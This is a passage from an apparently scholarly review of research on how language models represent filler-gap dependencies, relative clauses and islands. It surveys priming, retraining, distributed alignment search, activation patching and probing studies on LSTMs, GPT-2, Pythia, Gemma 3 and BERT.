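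Boguraev and Mahowald then used causal interventions on three of the smaller models, including GPT-2, changing each model's internal activity to see how its predictions changed. They first located activity that makes a model predict a gap in ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got __", then changed the same activity in the coordinated sentences. The effect was strong where the model already tended to expect a gap and weaker where it did not. They conclude that the models use their ordinary gap mechanism for these sentences and that something partly blocks it in the less acceptable ones.

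The evidence for the shared mechanism is stronger than for the other half of this conclusion, because the researchers located the activity in sentences without "and". The weaker effect in unacceptable sentences could be partly due to the low probability that the models already gave to a gap there.

In a further experiment, the researchers looked for the source of the blocking. They trained interventions to make a model treat an unacceptable combination, such as "baked cookies and won", like an acceptable one, such as "looked down and saw". These interventions also worked on combinations left out of the training. The activity the researchers identified varied gradually across all 33 combinations, in line with how strongly the model linked the filler to the gap.

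Some of this activity was already present at the first verb, before the model reached the verb with the gap. The acceptable combinations often begin with a verb that has no object, like "looked down", while the unacceptable ones tend to begin with a verb and its object, like "baked cookies". A simple classifier given only numerical representations of the words in the first verb phrase correctly sorted all 16 combinations in this experiment. The models could therefore be relying on properties of particular words. People may do the same. Fergus and colleagues suggest that acceptability depends on whether the two verbs describe a single complex event, and perhaps also on whether the first verb takes an object.

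Boguraev and Mahowald also ran 100,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg books through GPT-2 to see which words produced similar activity. The "and" in "started up and said" resembled the "and" of acceptable combinations, as did "to" when it expressed a purpose. The "and" in "books and papers" resembled the "and" of unacceptable ones. They suggest that the model represents "and" differently when it links steps of one event than when it lists things. They describe this analysis as qualitative and propose testing the idea on people.

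### Scoring graded judgments

If acceptability is a matter of degree, a test that labels every sentence as right or wrong can penalize a model whose predictions match people's judgments. For example, a benchmark that strictly applied the rule about "and" would mark "what she looked down and saw" as ungrammatical and count a model's prediction of a gap there as an error.

The usual criteria for islands also ignore how bad people find the gap. Some require a filler to have no effect inside an island, which is too strict when people find the gap only somewhat bad. Others accept any significant reduction in the effect, even when people reject the gap completely. If a filler's effect drops significantly, from 8 bits for a permitted gap to 4 bits inside an island, the model fails the first kind of test and passes the second, but neither result shows whether 4 bits matches human judgments.

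Comparing models with human ratings of the same sentences avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but a correlation measures only relative differences. Adding 5 bits to every licensing interaction would leave the correlation unchanged, even if the model then expected a gap in every sentence. Researchers therefore also need to check which continuation the model prefers, as Boguraev and Mahowald did. Because each average rating comes from only about 20 people, some of the mismatch between models and humans comes from noise in the ratings.

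In the 2018 and 2019 experiments, a filler's effect shrank but did not always disappear for extraction from relative clauses. Neither study collected human ratings of its sentences, so the remaining effect could be a model error or could match people's own weak acceptance of such sentences.

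## Do relative clauses and other gap constructions share one representation?

A model could pass every test described so far by learning separate patterns for embedded questions, clefts and relative clauses, each of which could respect nesting and islands. Linguists describe a single relation between filler and gap that all these constructions share. A test on one construction cannot show whether a model has learned that relation.

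A shared representation would help a model most with rare constructions. In 16,622 sentences of English web text, Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 relative clauses but only six topicalizations, such as "Actually, the boy the man liked". If a model had already learned one general filler-gap relation, it would only need to discover that a fronted phrase can be a filler. If it learned each construction separately, it would have to work out from a handful of examples that a fronted phrase needs a gap, that the gap can be several clauses away and that islands block the dependency.

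"Sharing" can mean that a trained model uses the same internal activity for two constructions, or that learning one construction improves the model's predictions for another. A model might learn two constructions separately and still handle them the same way. Experiments on the two kinds of sharing have produced different results.

### Priming with relative clauses

People who have just read or used a sentence structure tend to expect it again, an effect called priming. If one structure primes another, their mental representations probably have something in common. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, applied this reasoning to 75 LSTMs, each trained on 2 to 20 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They continued each network's training on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how far surprisal fell on 50 sentences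 of the same type or another. The two sets of sentences shared almost no content words.

| Sentence type | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country. |
| The same without "that" | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country. |
| Passive relative | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
| The same without "that was" | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
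| Subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings. |
| Coordination, plausible | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings. |
| Coordination, often implausible | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country. |

Surprisal can fall further on sentences that were initially more surprising, so the researchers corrected for each type's initial surprisal. After the correction, every type primed itself more than it primed the others. Relative clauses also primed other kinds of relative clause more than they primed coordination. A gap is the only feature all five kinds of relative clause share, so this result looked like evidence that the networks represented gaps in general.

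A comparison with untrained networks undermined that interpretation. These networks had seen only the 20 sentences, yet they grouped relative clauses as strongly as the trained ones did. Prasad and colleagues suggest that this was because the word "and" appeared in every coordination sentence and in none of the relative clauses. The trained networks did group narrower sets, such as relative clauses of exactly the same type, more strongly than the untrained ones, but the sentences in those sets also share words such as "that" or "by".

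Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, then repeated the experiment with two baselines that could not have used sentence structure. One was an n-gram model with access to at most four words at a time. The other used trained LSTMs but scrambled the word order of the 20 priming sentences. In both cases, six of the seven sentence types primed themselves more than the others. Scrambled relative clauses even primed other relative clauses more than they primed coordination.

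Both baselines produced smaller effects than the original experiment, so structure may have contributed to the original result. But Prasad and colleagues set no minimum size for a meaningful effect, and Kodner and Gupta point out that the baselines would have passed the same test.

### The dependency without its constraints

Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, applied priming to a wider range of constructions and included a scrambled baseline from the start. They primed five LSTMs with 15 sentences per construction and tested them on 25. Some sentences had acceptable gaps, as in "Who is it probable that Bill likes __?", and others had gaps inside islands, as in "\*What did you go home because you needed to do __?"

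The acceptable and unacceptable sentences each primed the other more than scrambled versions did. According to the researchers, the two groups share an apparent filler that needs a gap, so they concluded that the networks represent the existence of a filler-gap dependency in a general way.

Scrambling controls well for individual words but not for their local order. Most of the example sentences are questions that begin with sequences such as "What did" or "Who is", which scrambling breaks up. A network that had only become better at predicting the start of a question would also have beaten the baseline. Kodner and Gupta's n-gram results show that local word order alone can produce some priming.

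The researchers also looked in the networks for four constraints that syntacticians have proposed to explain why gaps can occur in some places but not others. If a network represented one of these constraints, sentences that obey it should prime other sentences that obey it, even in a different construction.

| Constraint | Rough content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjacency | A filler moves in steps, and each landing place on the way must be free. | Unrelated gap sentences primed more than sentences under the same constraint. |
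| Empty Category Principle | The surrounding structure must identify the position of the gap. | Obeying sentences primed violations more than they primed each other. |
| L-marking | A filler can leave only a phrase that gets its role from a word such as a verb. | Obeying sentences primed violations more than they primed each other. |
| D-linking | A filler such as "which book" makes some doubtful gaps more acceptable than "what" does. | Sentences of this kind primed each other. |

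D-linking seemed to be an exception, but the D-linked sentences all contain "which", so a network could have grouped them by that word. The researchers therefore tested whether "which book", which makes the doubtful sentences more acceptable to people, also lowered their surprisal, and found that surprisal rose. This check is weak because they averaged surprisal over the whole sentence, and a phrase such as "which book" is harder to predict than "what".

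Bhattacharya and van Schijndel did not find the four constraints in the networks, but they concede that these constraints may not be the right theory of English. The networks may therefore have learned other general restrictions on gaps. Still, the result fits the doubts that Chaves raised about such networks in the same year.

### Adding examples of one construction

If a network has one general representation of gaps, examples of one construction should help it with the others. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested this by retraining the Wikipedia LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on its original text plus 864 new sentences. Half were clefts with a gap, such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought __ today", and half were similar sentences without one, such as "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today".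 In a second experiment, they instead added 864 sentences with and without topicalization.

The table gives regression coefficients that measure how strongly each version of the network linked fillers to gaps. The signs are reversed here so that a positive value means the expected pattern, as it does for the licensing interaction.

| Construction tested | Original | Clefts added | Topicalization added |
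|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Cleft | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| "Tough" construction | 1.89 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| Topicalization, with an opening phrase in the comparison sentence | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.12 |
| Topicalization, without one | −0.14 | −0.55 | 0.06 |

Adding clefts to the training data did not produce the correct pattern for topicalization and, if anything, made it worse. Adding topicalization itself taught the network only part of the pattern. A fronted phrase now made a gap less surprising, as it should, but it also made a filled position less surprising, when it should have made it more surprising. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learned each construction separately, from surface properties of the text.

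They also tested whether the network treated relative clauses as islands. In "tough" sentences, before the retraining, a filler had less effect on a gap inside a relative clause than on a permitted gap. This difference disappeared after the network trained on clefts, so it handled "\*These snacks are tough to buy the bag that carried __ here" like a sentence with a permitted gap. But in embedded questions, the filler's effect on a gap inside a relative clause became indistinguishable from zero, which is the correct pattern. The researchers are cautious about this improvement because they had far fewer test sentences for embedded questions.

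However, the added clefts barely changed the network's result on simple clefts, which went from 0.95 to 1.02. The network learned so little about clefts from them that it had little to transfer to other constructions. The experiment is better evidence that a few hundred sentences are too few to improve this network than that the network represents each construction separately.

### Distributed alignment search, step by step

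In priming and retraining studies, researchers change a model and then infer its representations from its new predictions. A causal intervention, as in the experiments on coordination, changes only the model's internal activity. Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed to find activity that carries particular information.

At each layer, a transformer represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The method looks for one direction in the space of these vectors such that moving along it turns a filler "on" or "off". It uses a pair of sentence openings:

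- Source: The boy who the man liked (next word: "was")
- Base: The boy and the man liked (next word: "him")

For a given layer, word position and direction a, the intervention works as follows:

1. Run the model on the source and record its vector s at the chosen layer and position, for instance at "liked".
2. Run the model on the base up to the same layer and position, where its vector is b.
3. Calculate s·a and b·a, which measure how far each vector extends in the direction a. (The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.)
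4. Replace b with b + (s·a − b·a)a.
5. Let the model finish its computation and record the probabilities of the next word.

If a has length 1, the new vector matches the source along a and the base in every direction at right angles to it. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers instead of thousands, with a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (3, 4). Then:

- b·a = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2
- s·a = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5
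- new vector = (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The new vector has a component of 5 along a, the same as the source. Its component along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to a, is still 1, as in the base. The source's component in that direction is 0.

The direction a starts out random. Training then adjusts it so that the intervention makes the source's next word as probable as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. Each layer and position requires a separate direction.

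To measure the effect, Boguraev and colleagues used a log-odds score from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark for methods of this kind. Writing p for probabilities before the intervention and p* for those after it, the score for the pair above is:

Score = ln [ p(him) / p(was) × p*(was) / p*(him) ]

With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| After "The boy and the man liked" | "him" | "was" | Odds |
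|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 to 1 for "him" |
| After the intervention | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 to 1 for "was" |

The score is ln(20 × 5) = ln 100, or about 4.6. A score of 0 means no effect, and 10 means the odds changed by a factor of about 22,000.

If the intervention made the model predict the same thing it predicts after the source, this score would equal the licensing interaction for that pair, except that it uses natural logarithms instead of base 2. Both measure a shift in the model's predictions, not which continuation it prefers outright.

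Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, and distributed alignment search had the largest effects. But it also worked when they replaced the correct next words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, its average score on the real tasks was 9.58, only 2.99 higher than on the arbitrary ones by their measure. It also had some effect in a newly initialised network. A high score on the construction used to train the direction is therefore weak evidence. A direction learned from clefts that also works on relative clauses is better evidence, because it was not fitted to relative clauses.

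### Seven constructions in the Pythia models

Boguraev and colleagues looked for this kind of transfer in the 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter versions of Pythia, a family of openly available transformers. They used seven constructions, shown here with frequency counts from their web text.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Next word with / without | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
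| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him | 504 |
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | full stop / him | 308 (both types) |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | full stop / him | 308 (both types) |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | question mark / him | 82 |
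| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | full stop / the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | full stop / the boy | 6 |

They trained directions on 200 sentences and their matched counterparts, at every layer and every position from the filler onwards. For each position, they kept the score from the layer where the intervention worked best. They trained some directions on a single construction and others on six of the seven, keeping the seventh for testing.

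Two controls tested whether the directions' effects were specific to gaps. One was subject-verb agreement, as in "The boy that the man liked is" and "The boys that the man liked are", which also requires carrying information from an early word to a later one. The other compared intransitive verbs, as in "some man ran", which can end with a full stop, with transitive verbs, as in "that boy liked", which continues with "him". This second control has the same possible next words as an embedded question, so a direction that simply made full stops more likely would have worked there too.

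Directions learned from gap constructions worked much better on other gap constructions than on either control. The difference was significant at every position in one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences. The following scores show how much the results depended on the construction and how much on animacy, or whether the missing phrase referred to a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). They are calculated from the study's regression results for the model with 1.4 billion parameters.

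| Position of the intervention | Same construction, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Same construction, different animacy | New construction, different animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Noun ("man") | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Verb ("liked") | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

At the verb, where the model has to predict whether an object follows, a direction learned from the other six constructions worked almost as well as one learned from the test construction, and the difference was not significant. At the filler, testing on a new construction halved the score, which is unsurprising since the fillers range from "who" to "the boy".

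At the verb, changing the animacy had a larger effect than changing the construction, although "who" and "what" questions have the same syntax. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the lexical boost in human priming, where one sentence primes another more strongly if the two share words. A more mundane possibility is that the direction partly encodes "him", and so loses some of its effect when the change in animacy replaces "him" with "it" as one of the two words being compared. Under either explanation, the direction encodes more than an abstract signal that a gap is coming.

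These tests used short template sentences with similar vocabulary in every construction. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* found that directions learned from such sentences failed on new words and templates, but it still found a shared mechanism using a method that doesn't learn a direction.

### Relative clauses share less

Directions learned from other constructions transferred noticeably less well to relative clauses and embedded questions than to the rest. Boguraev and colleagues considered whether these two constructions have largely separate mechanisms or whether transfer runs mainly one way. To distinguish these explanations, they trained directions on one construction at a time and measured transfer between every pair.

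Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, and frequent ones tended weakly to provide more. Pseudo-clefts received a lot. Embedded questions received little but provided useful directions for rarer constructions. Relative clauses, the most frequent construction, received and provided little.

The researchers suggest that a model sees frequent constructions often enough to develop a robust mechanism for each, while rare constructions rely on the mechanisms of similar, more common ones. Transfer was generally stronger between constructions that shared properties such as the type of filler or the kind of phrase that contains the clause. The relative clause is the only one of the seven constructions that occurs inside a noun phrase. Topicalization is also unlike the frequent constructions, and it received little transfer despite being rare.

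This account was devised partly to explain the exceptions, and seven constructions are too few to test it well. Only the relative clause sits inside a noun phrase, so the weak transfer could instead come from something else peculiar to the relative-clause sentences. For example, the direction learned from relative clauses may partly encode the difference between "who" and "and". The next word, "was", is a less likely cause, because pseudo-clefts also continue with "was" and received plenty of transfer.

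The study tested only relative clauses that begin with "who" or "which", not ones with "that", such as "the person that they sold the land to". Clefts, the nearest equivalent it tested, shared a mechanism with other constructions. This suggests that some sharing does not require a wh-word, but the result may not hold for relative clauses with "that".

### Transfer across a clause boundary

A general rule for gaps should apply however many clauses separate the filler from the gap. Boguraev and colleagues therefore applied directions learned from sentences with one clause to sentences with two, such as "The boy who the nurse said that the man liked".

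The directions worked at "who", "the" and "nurse", before the sentence type is clear. Their effect dropped sharply at "said", stayed low through "that" and the second "the", and rose again towards "liked", where it was clearly above chance. Directions learned from two-clause sentences were much more effective in the second clause. The researchers conclude that the models use different mechanisms for gaps in main and embedded clauses.

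The drop at "said" has a simpler explanation. In the one-clause sentences, the verb is the last word before the gap, so a direction learned there may represent "a gap comes next". After "said", the model should keep the filler available for a later gap. The one-clause direction could therefore fail at "said" and recover at "liked" because the model distinguishes a gap that comes later from one that comes next, as any successful model must. The weaker effect at "liked" is harder to reconcile with a single rule that ignores depth.

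A linear rule could also produce sharing between constructions. A model that predicted one missing phrase after any filler, regardless of clause structure, could use the same direction for questions, clefts and relative clauses. The experiment therefore shows that the models treat gaps in a partly general way, but it does not show that they treat them hierarchically.

### How the results can coexist

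Howitt and colleagues found almost no transfer from one construction to another, while Boguraev and colleagues found extensive transfer, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Howitt and colleagues | Boguraev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LSTM with two layers of 650 units | transformers with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Training text | 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, plus 864 sentences | a very large collection, mostly from the web |
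| What the researchers changed | the training text | one direction of internal activity |
| Evidence of sharing | better predictions for other constructions | the same direction works in other constructions |
| Role of relative clauses | islands only | a gap construction |

The larger models had far more text from which to learn what the constructions have in common. An LSTM of this size may have relied on separate surface patterns, where a transformer trained on more text could learn a general one. But the amount of text is probably not the whole explanation, because Desai and Nair found some transfer between questions and topicalization in a small transformer trained on about 100 million words.

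The difference in measures alone could explain the conflict. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel used LSTMs similar to Howitt and colleagues' and trained them on a similar amount of Wikipedia text, yet they reported a shared representation. Their priming measure counted any extra fall in surprisal as evidence of sharing, whereas Howitt and colleagues tested whether the network had learned the dependency in both directions and disregarded small changes in the size of the effect.

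A shared direction in a trained model also doesn't mean that adding a few hundred clefts to the training data will strengthen it. A network could learn from them that "It is these snacks that" often comes before a gap, without changing anything it uses for questions.

The two studies' results partly agree on topicalization. The LSTM did not learn it from the original text or the extra clefts, and in Pythia it received unusually little transfer for such a rare construction. Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by training several copies of one transformer on text with different numbers of clefts, then measuring both each copy's predictions for relative clauses and the transfer of directions between clefts and relative clauses.

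## Which parts of a model carry the filler's information to the gap?

After "The boy who the man liked", a transformer predicts the next word from the vector it has built for "liked". That vector has to reflect that the third word was "who" rather than "and", so some part of the model must carry this information to "liked". The directions that Boguraev and colleagues trained show at which words the information is present, but not which components put it there.

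### Attention heads and MLP blocks

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has two kinds of component.

An attention head adds a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector. A layer contains several heads, and some have recognisable roles. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes heads in BERT that link verbs to their direct objects.

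An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector of one token without access to any other token.

Only attention heads can move information between words. The word "liked" is the same in "The boy who the man liked" and "The boy and the man liked", so any difference between its two vectors must come from attention. MLP blocks can process the filler's information before attention moves it from "who" or after it reaches "liked".

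Pythia 1B, the main model in this section, has 16 layers with eight heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 7.5 is the sixth head of the eighth layer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces the output of one component with its output from another sentence. For the pair above, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The boy who the man liked" and save the output of every component at every word.
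2. Run the model on "The boy and the man liked", but replace one output, such as that of head 7.5 at "liked", with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers continue from the changed value, and record the probabilities of "was" and "him".
4. Repeat for every other component and word.

If "was" becomes more probable relative to "him", the component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. Replacing a component that does the same thing in both sentences has almost no effect, because the replacement is nearly identical to the original.

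Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patching result concerns only the difference between the chosen prompts. Here the "who" sentence has an embedded clause and a gap that the other sentence lacks, and a single pair cannot show which one a head responds to.

The direction of the replacement also affects what it tests. Moving an output from the "who" sentence into the "and" sentence tests whether that output is enough to create an expectation of a gap. Replacing the output in the "who" sentence with the one from the "and" sentence tests whether the model needs the original to maintain that expectation. If two heads both deliver the filler's information and either one is enough, replacing only one of them in the "who" sentence would change little, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Some models also have backup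 heads that become active only when another head fails. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### The path from filler to verb

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka patched Pythia 1B on the same seven constructions that Boguraev and colleagues used, including relative clauses and topicalization. They generated the sentences from a vocabulary of 4,275 words and used 200 test items per construction. The test items included each sentence pair in both directions, so the average scores show that a component matters but not whether it is necessary or sufficient.

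The control prompts were "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", which should continue with "France" and "Italy". They also require the model to carry information from an early word to the last one, over a similar distance, but they test knowledge of geography instead of syntax.

All seven gap constructions showed much the same path:

1. In the early layers, MLP blocks process the filler at its own position.
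2. In the middle layers, a few attention heads carry information from the filler to the verb. Heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 have the largest effects.
3. In the later layers, MLP blocks at the verb turn this information into a prediction.

When the researchers replaced the verb's entire vector, the effect rose sharply around layer 7, where two of the three heads are. The capital-city sentences showed a different pattern, so these heads don't simply carry any early word to the end of a sentence. The same heads stood out in 20 embedded questions from real web text.

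Kumon and Yanaka interpret the early MLP activity as encoding the filler's syntactic role. Patching does not establish this, because it shows where a difference in activity affects the model's output but not what the activity represents.

Boguraev and Mahowald found a similar split between attention and MLP blocks in GPT-2 and two other small models. They applied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the prediction, to attention and MLP activity separately. For each direction, they subtracted the effect of a control direction trained on the same sentences with the correct answers swapped, to remove effects that come only from the training. Attention had its effect earlier, which suggests that it moves the information and the MLP blocks then process it.

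Another of Kumon and Yanaka's experiments shows that patching does not always produce a shared pattern. It tested words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a licensor earlier in the sentence, as in "No student liked any" compared with "\*The student liked any". The important heads and layers varied across eight types of licensor, and the researchers found no common mechanism.

They patched components one at a time, which is a limitation because head 9.2 comes two layers after the other two heads and may depend on their output. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that such measurements generally cannot show whether a head would have the same effect if an earlier head changed. They tested this by changing two heads together in a part of GPT-2 small that predicts names. In the median run, the later head's effect changed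 by only 2.62% of its typical size. The separate measurements were therefore reliable there, but they may not be for the gap heads.

### Training steps, model size and Gemma 3

Kumon and Yanaka patched checkpoints of the Pythia models from step 1,000 to step 143,000, the end of training. The effects of patching grew throughout, fastest in early layers. Effects for embedded questions approached their final strength sooner than those for the rarer pseudo-clefts. For both constructions, the effects of individual heads grew faster than the effect of replacing a word's whole vector. The heads may therefore learn to carry the filler's information to the verb before the rest of the model makes full use of it.

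| Model | Layers | Result for gap constructions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 16 | shared mechanism with a few heads in the middle layers |
| Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 | shared mechanism in earlier layers, with similar patterns in both models |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | shared mechanism in earlier layers than in Pythia 1B |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | shared mechanism in earlier layers than in Pythia 1B |

The two larger Pythia models have the same number of layers but different vector sizes. Their similarity suggests that where the mechanism forms depends more on the number of layers than on vector size.

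In Gemma 3, a more recent model family from Google, the scores were higher for relative clauses than for the other constructions. The score measures a shift in the model's predictions, so it may be higher because the model distinguishes the two original sentences more strongly, not because relative clauses have a different mechanism.

Patching requires access to a model's internal activity, so this evidence comes from models that researchers can download. None of those tested here has more than 12 billion parameters.

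### What happens when the heads are amplified?

If heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 help Pythia 1B handle gaps, amplifying them should strengthen its preference for grammatical sentences. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' output by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, using only pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens.

Amplifying the heads raised accuracy on the filler-gap sets or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. On most sets with room for improvement, accuracy rose steadily with the scaling factor. On one set, however, the model did better with weakened heads than with normal ones. Accuracy improved on subject gaps, prepositional-object gaps and long-distance dependencies, even though the researchers had identified the heads using object gaps.

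According to the earlier formulas for BLiMP, strengthening the filler's effects should improve performance on pairs both with and without a gap. Reducing the model's bias towards "that" would help on pairs with a gap but weaken the correct preference in pairs without one. The results fit a stronger filler effect, but accuracy on the pairs without a gap was probably too high to reveal a small loss.

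Accuracy also rose in other categories:

- **Agreement:** all the gains came from sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, inside a relative clause or a prepositional phrase.
- **Islands:** the model more often preferred the acceptable sentence.
- **Other dependencies:** accuracy improved on words such as "any", on quantifiers, and on binding, which governs what pronouns and reflexives can refer to.

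The improvement on islands is surprising if the heads only make gaps more probable, since that should make forbidden gaps more probable too. But many island pairs don't show whether the model has learned where gaps are forbidden. For example, BLiMP contrasts "Who should Derek hug after shocking Richard?" with "\*Who should Derek hug Richard after shocking?" Raising the probability of a gap after "hug" makes "Richard" less probable there, which favors the correct sentence even if the model has learned nothing about adjunct islands.

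The researchers also amplified the corresponding heads in a version of Gemma 3 1B trained to follow instructions. They tested it on HANS, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, in which shared words are a misleading cue. Amplifying the heads by a factor of 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, a small gain on a test where guessing gives 50%.

### Gap heads or structure heads?

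Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the three heads may capture hierarchical dependencies in general, not only those between fillers and gaps. The agreement results support this, because a model has to identify where a relative clause ends both to predict a gap and to predict the right verb form after the clause.

A less specific explanation is that amplification gives the model's predictions more information from distant words. That could help with almost any long dependency, whether or not the heads represent structure. The gains on "any" fit this explanation, since patching had found no single mechanism for those sentences. Amplifying three other heads in the same layers would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers do not report this test.

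Other evidence suggests that some model components are specific to agreement. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they selected the 1% of units (single numbers in a layer's output vector) whose activity differed most between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. The average loss ranged from under 1 point in one model to 21 in another.

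Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other grammatical phenomena. The attention heads could still be general-purpose, delivering information about clause structure that separate units then use to choose a verb form or predict a gap.

### When a trained direction meets new words

Kumon and Yanaka also applied distributed alignment search to their sentences. They trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh, first with the training vocabulary and then with entirely different words in a second set of templates. The directions did not generalise to the second test, while patching gave consistent results on both. Changing the learning rate or training length made little difference.

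The trained method could also mislead researchers about familiar words. When Kumon and Yanaka applied it to a layer's combined attention output, its scores were lower than those from patching, especially in the early and middle layers. Relying on these scores would have meant overestimating the role of later layers. Directions trained on individual heads agreed better with patching.

Patching supports the broad finding of Boguraev and colleagues that gap constructions share mechanisms. Their finer comparisons are less secure, because a direction that has overfitted to particular words may transfer poorly to relative clauses. Desai and Nair conclude that the shared mechanism is sensitive to individual items, but they trained their directions on sentences built from 50 nouns and 30 verbs, so some of that sensitivity may also come from the method.

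However, patching copies a component's complete output from a matching sentence, so nothing learned from one sentence has to work in another. If head 7.5 carried the filler's information in one form for questions and in an unrelated form for relative clauses, patching would still identify it in both. Patching therefore shows that constructions share components, but not that they share a representation within them. A direction that transfers between constructions is better evidence of a shared representation, but Kumon and Yanaka's results limit that evidence to vocabulary and templates like those used in training.

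### Changing where the relative clause ends

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel and colleagues altered BERT's information about clause boundaries and measured the effect on verb agreement. They hid the main verb in sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy" and had BERT predict it. If BERT treated that verb as part of the relative clause, it should favor "are", which agrees with "officers" rather than "skater".

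They made this change in three steps:

1. They trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of words inside relative clauses from those outside. They repeated this until they had eight directions at right angles to one another, removing each direction before looking for the next.
2. At one layer, they changed the hidden verb's vector so that all eight classifiers would place the verb inside the clause. They left the rest of the vector intact.
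3. They let BERT continue and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are".

Suppose that negative values along one direction mean "outside", and the verb's value is −0.5. The researchers would have reversed the sign and multiplied by 4 to get +2. To strengthen the correct analysis instead, they would have changed the value to −2. The classifiers' training sentences contained only past-tense verbs, so the directions were unlikely to carry information about singular and plural.

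The error probability is the wrong form's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". When the two nouns differed in number, BERT-base, which has 12 layers, had an error probability of about 8% before the intervention.

| Change to the hidden verb | Largest change in error probability |
|---|---|
| Marked as inside the clause | +14 percentage points (layer 7) |
| Marked as outside the clause | −2 points (layer 6) |
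| Marked as outside, in sentences BERT originally got wrong | −16 points (layer 6) |

The intervention had no significant effect on sentences with no relative clause or with two nouns of the same number, where the verb's position should not affect agreement. Random directions produced small changes that did not follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's representation of clause boundaries is partly general.

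This is direct evidence that a model uses the end of a relative clause when it chooses a verb. It does not show that the model can track arbitrarily deep nesting, because Ravfogel and colleagues excluded relative clauses nested inside others and used only two labels, inside and outside. BERT also had access to the words after the hidden verb, unlike models that predict text from left to right.

The classifiers identified words inside relative clauses with over 90% accuracy from every layer above the initial word embeddings. But only changes to the middle layers (about 5 to 8) affected agreement as predicted. The other layers contained information about the clause boundary that had no detectable influence on the verb.

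### Reading syntax with probes

The classifiers in that experiment are probes, small models that researchers train to predict a property from a language model's activations without changing the language model. Graichen and colleagues count 147 studies of syntax that used probes.

Gaps are hard to probe because there is no word at the gap whose activations a researcher could read. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, tried to detect other silent structure indirectly. She used a structural probe, which learns a matrix B that turns the vectors h of two words into an estimate of their distance in a sentence's tree:

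distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Her probe learned from dependency trees, which contain only pronounced words. In such a tree, "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have the same structure, and "They" is two links from "annoy" in both. In generative syntax, "wanted" takes a larger clause than "seemed" does, with more silent elements. The probe's distances between content words were longer with "wanted", as this theory predicts, but distances involving "to" fit the prediction less well.

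Kennedy takes this as evidence that models have learned the deeper structure. But "want" and "seem" also differ in meaning, and she used only six verbs of each type. Even if the difference is syntactic, the experiment does not show that the models use it to predict words.

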